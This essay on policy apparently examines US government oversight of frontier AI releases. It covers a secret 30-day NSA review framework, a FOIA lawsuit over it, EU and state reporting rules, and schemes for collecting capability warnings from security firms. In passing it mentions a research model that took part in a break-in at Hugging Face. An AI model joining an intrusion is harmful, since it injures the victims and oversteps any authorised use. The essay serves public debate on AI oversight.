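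Some of the framework's contents have leaked. *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by the non-profit Protect Democracy, summarises press reports that cite people briefed at White House meetings. They described a 30-day review in which officials from several parts of the administration examine the model while it sits in a high-security environment that logs all access. The developer's own employees can use the model only under restrictions during the review. The framework reportedly covers only closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, and does not clearly define "closed" or "advanced".

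If the reports are right, the framework doesn't cover open models, which leaves a big gap in early warning. When GLM-5.3-Flash set a new record for Chinese models on Booz Allen's intrusion test, a private company noticed and published the result. The US government can't expect a Chinese developer to bring such a model to the NSA 30 days early, so apart from its own intelligence and testing, its first evidence is likely to come from tests by outsiders on or after release day.

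Protect Democracy requested the government's AI evaluation framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. On September 1, it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. By mid-September, the government had handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes them as revealing the framework only "very partly".

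On October 30 the government refused to release the rest. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) went through the government's list of the 30 records, which total 60 pages:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated July 31.
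- A seven-page draft of an executive order, from May, discusses the legal authority.
- The other 28 records are messages, nearly all of them emails, telling AI developers which trusted partners may have early access to a covered model. They date from June 25 to September 17.

The government was therefore approving partners five weeks before it finished the framework. This matches what companies said at the time. In late June, OpenAI limited its new models to partners the government had vetted, and Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for an undisclosed set of partners.

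In the October letter, the government argued that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security". The exemption it cited for this covers properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. Either the government classified the framework later or the official was imprecise. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

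### Testing agreements, the EU and the states

CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under its earlier name. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after their release, so government scientists can run their own tests and tell other agencies the results without waiting for a system card.

The public may no longer hear about these warnings. In June, Senator Budd (2026) wrote a letter about reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If that instruction still stands, US officials still get early warnings from CAISI, but businesses and other governments lose scores from one of the few testers with nothing to sell.

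In the European Union and some US states, developers have reporting duties. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the United States, Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, describes New York and California as having passed a series of laws on frontier models. The main reporting duties, in the form in which they were adopted, are:

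| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that signed it, for their most advanced models | A report with test results and risk assessments | Normally by release |
| EU Code of Practice | The same developers | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California's 2025 frontier AI law | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
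| California's 2025 frontier AI law | The largest of these developers | Summaries of catastrophic risks from models used internally | Usually every three months |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

Most of these duties concern incidents, which are usually a late sign of capability. If a model suddenly doubled its score on a hacking test but hurt no one, its developer would have no incident to report. The EU's model report contains capability results, but a developer can send it on the day of release. In the earlier example, where a testing firm sees a jump on March 10 and the model launches on March 22, the European authorities might learn of the jump 12 days after the tester did.

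California's summaries of internal risks are the most interesting for early warning because they cover models that a company never plans to sell, such as the research model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in. But the summaries come only every three months, so one could easily arrive after a model has gone from ordinary to dangerous.

All the compulsory duties fall on developers. California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so XBOW could report one if it saw it, but a surprising test result wouldn't qualify. Under the EU code, developers must keep monitoring their models after release, for example by collecting feedback from users. XBOW's findings could reach the European authorities this way if XBOW told the developer and the developer passed them on.

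These state duties may not last. Pillsbury also mentions a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

### Criticisms of the federal system

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. Experts outside the government can't catch a mistake. This is a problem for early warning because, if the agency lowered its threshold between two models, the second might become "covered" without being any more capable. A company told of the decision couldn't tell whether the threshold had dropped or capability had risen.

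The federation proposes handing the assessment to government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or MITRE's security centre. They already have secure buildings and contracts with the defence department, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that the extra step would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have the staff.

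That seems right about money but less certain about time. The government has up to 30 days, and some evaluations of worrying capabilities take a couple of weeks. The assessors might add almost no delay if they worked alongside the NSA, but they could use up much of the remaining time if they started only after the NSA had finished.

Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, was milder in his criticism. He told PBS that the order was "a step in the right direction" and welcomed its voluntary character, but worried that the criteria for choosing models were vague. The White House had already said that it was not overseeing all new models because that would chill free speech and innovation. The NSA may have broader ambitions. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency has taken a key role in the testing programme, though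 its deputy director didn't say which companies were participating.

Other critics doubt that the framework is really voluntary. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system. The best evidence for this predates the framework. On June 12, according to Protect Democracy, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on June 30. A developer that knows this can happen may not feel free to refuse a request, and may hesitate to report a jump in capability that nobody has asked about. The same fear could affect XBOW, whose product would work less well if the government suspended the model inside it.

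The government has a reasonable case for keeping some things secret. A published set of hacking tasks could help attackers, and developers could train on it. If a threshold were published, a developer might keep a model's score just below it. The messages about trusted partners are based on developers' confidential customer lists, and publishing them would also show a hostile state which companies have the strongest models.

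These reasons apply much less to the reporting procedure. Truong and colleagues distinguish a test's content from its design, and the government could similarly hide the tasks while publishing who may report, to which office, and what happens next. A company can't use a channel whose rules it has never seen, or judge whether its finding is important enough to report without knowing the threshold.

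Semafor reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to release the framework. In August, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration to work with Congress on a public framework set in law. They argued that clear standards would preserve companies' incentive to build and use trusted American models while letting the government act quickly on real risks.

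The administration has so far preferred agreements with companies. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in late September. The plan includes independent audits and stronger internal controls. The signatories are developers and a chipmaker, so this plan doesn't give product companies a channel for warnings either.

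### What happened to voluntary threat sharing

O'Brien and colleagues treat the 2015 information-sharing law as a model. Under that law, CISA runs a scheme called Automated Indicator Sharing, in which participants' computers exchange signs of an attack, such as the internet address a piece of malicious software connects to. Companies that share through it get protection from lawsuits, and the public can't obtain what they submit through freedom of information requests.

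The results have been poor. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in September 2024 that participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators shared had dropped by 93%. One important reason was that one federal agency had stopped contributing because of security concerns. The inspector general also found that CISA lacked a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. A 2020 report had found that many indicators came with too little context for anyone to act on them.

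Throughout those years, the law let companies share safely, so a lack of legal protection can't explain why many didn't. They apparently didn't find it worth the effort.

The protection has also become less dependable since then. According to Protect Democracy, the law lapsed on September 30, 2025. Congress restored it six weeks later and then passed short extensions, the last of which ran to September 30, 2026. In August the Senate passed a stopgap that would extend it to December 11. Gold Eagle relies on the same law, and a senior official said that without it "this effort is fundamentally challenged". A company's lawyers would be right to hesitate to rely on immunity that Congress renews a few months at a time. The law also doesn't specifically mention AI, so it is unclear whether it would protect a report about a model's abilities.

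Capability warnings are only partly comparable to threat indicators, which are numerous, mostly worthless individually, and bring no publicity to the company that shares them. Jumps in capability are rare, and security companies are often keen to announce them, so a voluntary channel would probably get some reports. Results from firms that saw nothing unusual would be harder to get, but a government needs them to judge the alarming ones.

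Having fewer participants also makes missed jumps more likely. In the earlier example, 20 firms each have an independent 20% chance of noticing a hard-to-see jump, so the chance that all of them miss it is about 1%. That chance would rise to 13% if participation fell by the same proportion as in the threat-sharing scheme, leaving nine firms, and to 51% if only three firms took part.

### Three ways to get the reports

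A government that wants product companies' findings could require them, pay for them, or protect companies that volunteer them.

| Scheme | Speed | Coverage | Incentive to exaggerate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory reports | Depends on the deadline | Every firm the law names | Low for publicity, but firms may report too much to avoid penalties |
| Testing contracts paid by the government | Fast, if the contract sets a date | Only the firms and skills it pays for | Fairly low, though alarming results may help to renew the contract |
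| Protected voluntary reports | Fast from keen firms, slow from cautious ones | Patchy | High, because firms with dramatic results come forward |

Suppose a firm sees a jump in capability on March 10, before a launch on March 22. A contract that required a call the next day would give officials 11 days before the launch. A legal duty to report within 72 hours would give them nine. Under California's 15-day deadline for ordinary incidents, the report could arrive three days after the launch. A firm reporting voluntarily could call within the hour, but if its lawyers needed two weeks to approve the call, officials would hear two days after the launch.

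Mandatory reporting works best for developers, who have every new model first and already test it. It works poorly for product companies, because each designs its own tests and a law can't easily define a jump on them. A company could also avoid the duty by not testing, or by not comparing new models with old ones, and then the information the law was meant to collect would not exist.

Penalties for failing to report could also lead firms to send the coordinator more false alarms. Suppose 20 firms each test the same 20 releases in a year, four of which are jumps. If each firm reports half the jumps and 5% of the ordinary releases, the coordinator gets 40 correct reports and 16 false ones. If fear of a fine leads firms to report 75% of the jumps and 25% of the ordinary releases, the coordinator gets 60 correct reports and 80 false ones. An office of the size O'Brien and colleagues propose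 could process all 140, but it would gain very little from the extra reports, because it already received an average of ten correct reports per jump without the fine.

A government can contract with a firm to run the same test on every major release, including open models. The contract can require the firm to rerun older models, report when nothing has changed, and include the reporting fields listed earlier. Because the firm is paid whatever the result, this removes much of the selective reporting that makes capability gains look larger in voluntary reports than they are.

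Contracts have their own weaknesses. A firm that depends on government money may be inclined to keep the government worried. The government also has to choose which skills to pay firms to test, so it could miss a jump in one that nobody thought to test. And a contract with a product company doesn't provide early access, which only the developer can grant.

Voluntary reports can fill some of those gaps, because they come from whoever notices something. Keeping them confidential would make them more reliable, since a firm gains little from exaggerating to an official who can't repeat the claim in public. But it would remove the publicity that makes many firms want to report. A government could offset this by rewarding firms that have a good record, for example with early access to models as trusted partners. The selection criteria for trusted partners are still secret, so no company can yet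 work towards that reward.
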